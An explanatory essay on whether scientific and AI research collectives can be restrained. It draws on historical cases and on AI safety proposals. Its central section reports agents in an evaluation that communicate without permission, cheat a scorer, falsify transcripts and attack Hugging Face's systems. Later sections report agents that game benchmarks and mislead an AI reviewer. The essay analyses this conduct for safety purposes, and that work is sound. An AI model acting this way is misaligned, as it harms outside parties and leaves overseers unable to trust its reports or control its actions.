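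The scientists who built the atomic bomb had little say over how the government used it. Many had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not close, Joseph Rotblat resigned, but hardly anyone followed him. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public surrender terms. Truman probably never saw the petition. The two bombs killed well over 100,000 people. Historians still argue about whether the bombings shortened the war, but better physics could not have settled whether to drop the bombs.

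The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making drugs and vaccines. It secretly developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

Outsiders can find it very hard to detect this kind of dishonesty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American biologist Matthew Meselson, a prominent opponent of biological weapons, at first found their account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

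The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study deceived their subjects but openly published their findings in medical journals for decades. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, to see what the disease did without treatment. The doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. A cardiologist who read the findings, Irwin Schatz, wrote to object in 1965 and got no reply. The study ended in 1972, after a former employee, Peter Buxtun, gave the story to a journalist.

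The Tuskegee study was also poor science, because many of the men got some treatment elsewhere. But a better-controlled version would have been just as cruel. Forty years of published reports had not protected the men, so in 1974 Congress made advance review by a board a condition of federal funding for research on people.

### Moratoria and what enforced them

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered microbes could spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier.

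The next year, the NIH made these precautions a condition of funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants for trying an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients abroad in 1980. The pause had been easier to keep because it was short, the field was small, and many researchers wanted to avoid stricter laws.

The Asilomar conference dealt with accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, but their country's Biopreparat programme later used the new methods for weapons.

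Later moratoria had mixed results. In 2012 influenza researchers paused experiments on making bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and resumed a year later. From 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld new funding from some of this work. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui did so in China anyway, and announced the birth of twins in 2018. Most of his peers condemned him, but his prison sentence came from a Chinese court.

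Scientists' opinions helped shape the rules, but the rules had much more force when a funder or a court backed them. An AI research collective would also depend on outsiders for computing power, electricity and laboratories, so people could restrain it by withholding these. This would stop working if the collective could earn or steal enough to run itself.

### Well-ordered science

Someone still has to decide which ends are acceptable. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher argues that scientists can't do this by aiming at truth alone, because there are endless truths and most, such as the number of grains of sand on a particular beach, are not worth finding. Which truths matter depends partly on what people need.

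Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda matches what representatives of the public would choose under ideal conditions. The representatives would first learn from experts what research might achieve, and from one another what different people need. They would then revise their preferences and agree on which outcomes to seek. Experts would estimate how likely each project is to succeed, and the representatives would set the budget and rule out immoral methods. They would probably spend more on malaria research than drug companies do, and they would never have approved the Tuskegee syphilis study.

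Kitcher offers this as a standard for judging science and doesn't expect anyone to hold the meeting. The standard is hard to apply because people can disagree about what the imaginary representatives would decide, and even well-informed representatives might neglect basic research whose uses nobody can foresee. But it does explain why obedience is not enough to make a research collective safe. Biopreparat's scientists mostly did what their government wanted when they developed biological weapons. Törnberg notes that experiments can test whether a population of agents keeps to its objectives, but not whether those objectives are legitimate.

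### Directing agents or removing their goals

Evans and colleagues think institutions can both direct AI agents and correct their mistakes. Under their "institutional alignment", governments' AI systems would have explicit values such as fairness and due process, and they and companies' AI systems would audit each other. Evans and colleagues compare this to the separation of powers in the US constitution, on the principle that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. People would also hold some of the roles.

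But the separation of powers works partly because a legislature and a president often want different things. If most of the agents on both sides run on similar models, they may be willing to cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose building AI that has no goals of its own. Their "Scientist AI", described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would explain the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain its answers were. Scientist AI could help human scientists. It could also act as a guardrail for another AI system by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

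The guardrail's threshold would have to be very low for a large collective. If the guardrail allowed any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and the agents took ten million actions a day, it could let through up to ten seriously harmful actions a day on average. People could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. So even if a Scientist AI were accurate and honest and had no goals of its own, it would still serve whoever used it.

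*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could understand human suffering better than any doctor and still care only about making paperclips. The thesis counts against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out for itself what is right.

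Some philosophers reply that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Bostrom answers that a system might be extremely good at prediction and planning even if it lacked whatever makes moral knowledge motivating. His thesis is only about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals AI systems are likely to have. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which may make good aims much more likely than if goals were chosen at random. But the thesis does mean that a collective's good record of finding the truth isn't enough to show that its aims are good.

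### The Hugging Face incident

A large group of agents has already cooperated effectively towards an end that nobody had approved. In the OpenAI security evaluation of July 2026, about 1,200 agents communicated without permission. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof, but some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how an agent stuck on an impossible task set up an unauthorised message board and asked for help.

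Within hours, the agents on the board could produce the secret string for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had found the string. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and to disguise their cheating. Some looked for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 joined an attack on its systems.

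The agents organised themselves rather like a research community. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. When one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face, another reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds then switched to the attack. Sharing and checking results made the collective better at carrying out an attack it should not have made.

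The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found the string, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), all this work did not improve their scores. They had relied on the same published description and acted on the same mistake for days.

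The agents also falsified some of their records. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and that their usual target was the automated scorer. This is only mildly reassuring, because a person who relied on a falsified transcript would be misled whatever the agent's motive.

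Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One hesitated until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the post as authorisation. Others refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

The incident shows that current agents can form a capable collective without anyone designing it, and that the collective can adopt its own goals. It is weaker evidence about agents in a well-run institution. OpenAI was testing the models with reduced safeguards, and earlier training had rewarded similar cheating in the model mainly responsible. Later tests showed that the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could make such attacks over 100 times less likely. The agents also faced 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model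 had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Asaria and colleagues suggest giving agents a purpose, such as advancing a field, rather than a goal they must reach, so that stopping honestly counts as a result. They asked one group in Research City for a kind of mathematical proof that nobody had found. The group reported that it had failed and explained where each method got stuck. This was only one test, and a failed proof may be less tempting to hide than a failed exam.

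The investigation had limits too. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential material from the report. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgement calls. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they were often unreliable. OpenAI's own account is quite critical of the company. Staff had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was.

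Nobody ran the same agents without a message board, so we can't tell from the incident how much communication changed their aims. Controlled experiments suggest that organising agents into groups can change their aims. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams of models with single models on 12 business consulting and software tasks. The teams' solutions were more useful but less aligned, meaning further from what people would find acceptable, even though each team consisted of aligned models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina et al., 2026) simulated how opinions spread and found that pressure to conform can push individually aligned agents into lasting misalignment as a group.

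### AI systems that research AI safety

AI companies hope that agents will help solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the ends people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten faults, including deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them, and shared their results on a forum.

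The agents' score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Raising a model from 40% to 70% would count as 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores for each fault with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. An agent that scored 0.8, 0.5 and 0 would get 0, while an ordinary average would give it 0.43. This discouraged agents from improving only the easiest benchmark score.

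The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

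The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably benefited from luck. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the agents' model. Still, the agents found methods that worked, at about $4 an hour per agent compared with $150 for a person.

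The agents also cheated occasionally. An AI monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Developers would need weaker models to improve stronger ones like this if each generation of AI is to help align the next. But all the faults were already known and had existing tests to measure them, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to problems that are hard to measure.

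### Evidence when failure can't be tested

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the problems that are hard to measure could make the plan fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They point out that science usually survives its mistakes because later experiments reveal them. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible "aether", then gave it up after experiments failed to detect it and Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. But a company that wrongly concluded that a very powerful AI system was safe might release it and have no chance to correct the mistake.

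Developers would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how a model behaves in simulations, and somebody would have to combine it into an overall estimate of the risk. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is one in ten billion. But if there is a 2% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every dangerous model through, its chance of passing them all is at least 2%, however many tests of the same kind are added. Agents that share their training could easily design tests with a shared flaw. Bowkis and colleagues add that training agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

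Ordinary testing also can't rule out rare failures. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and for one in a billion, about three billion. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may be false if it can recognise a test.

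In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety claims should need stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse. He wants researchers to look for the worst case rather than report averages, and to have outsiders check their main claims. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found that nine discussed their limitations but none of the ten cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break the result. Because the sample was small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. He also chose the sample himself and coded it alone.

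Nuclear physicists have faced this problem. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely, so the physicists relied on calculations by Hans Bethe and others, which correctly showed that it would not happen. In 1954 American physicists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Both groups were highly competent, but before each test nobody could be sure from that alone that the calculation was right.

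Requiring stricter evidence would delay useful systems, and a careful company could lose business to a careless one. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and designed his standards for journals, funders and laboratories to apply. He doesn't claim that meeting them would prove a system safe, since no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose AI system might do. The standards would make it easier for outsiders to check the evidence before a company acted on it, but a regulator would still need the power to stop a release if the evidence was too weak.
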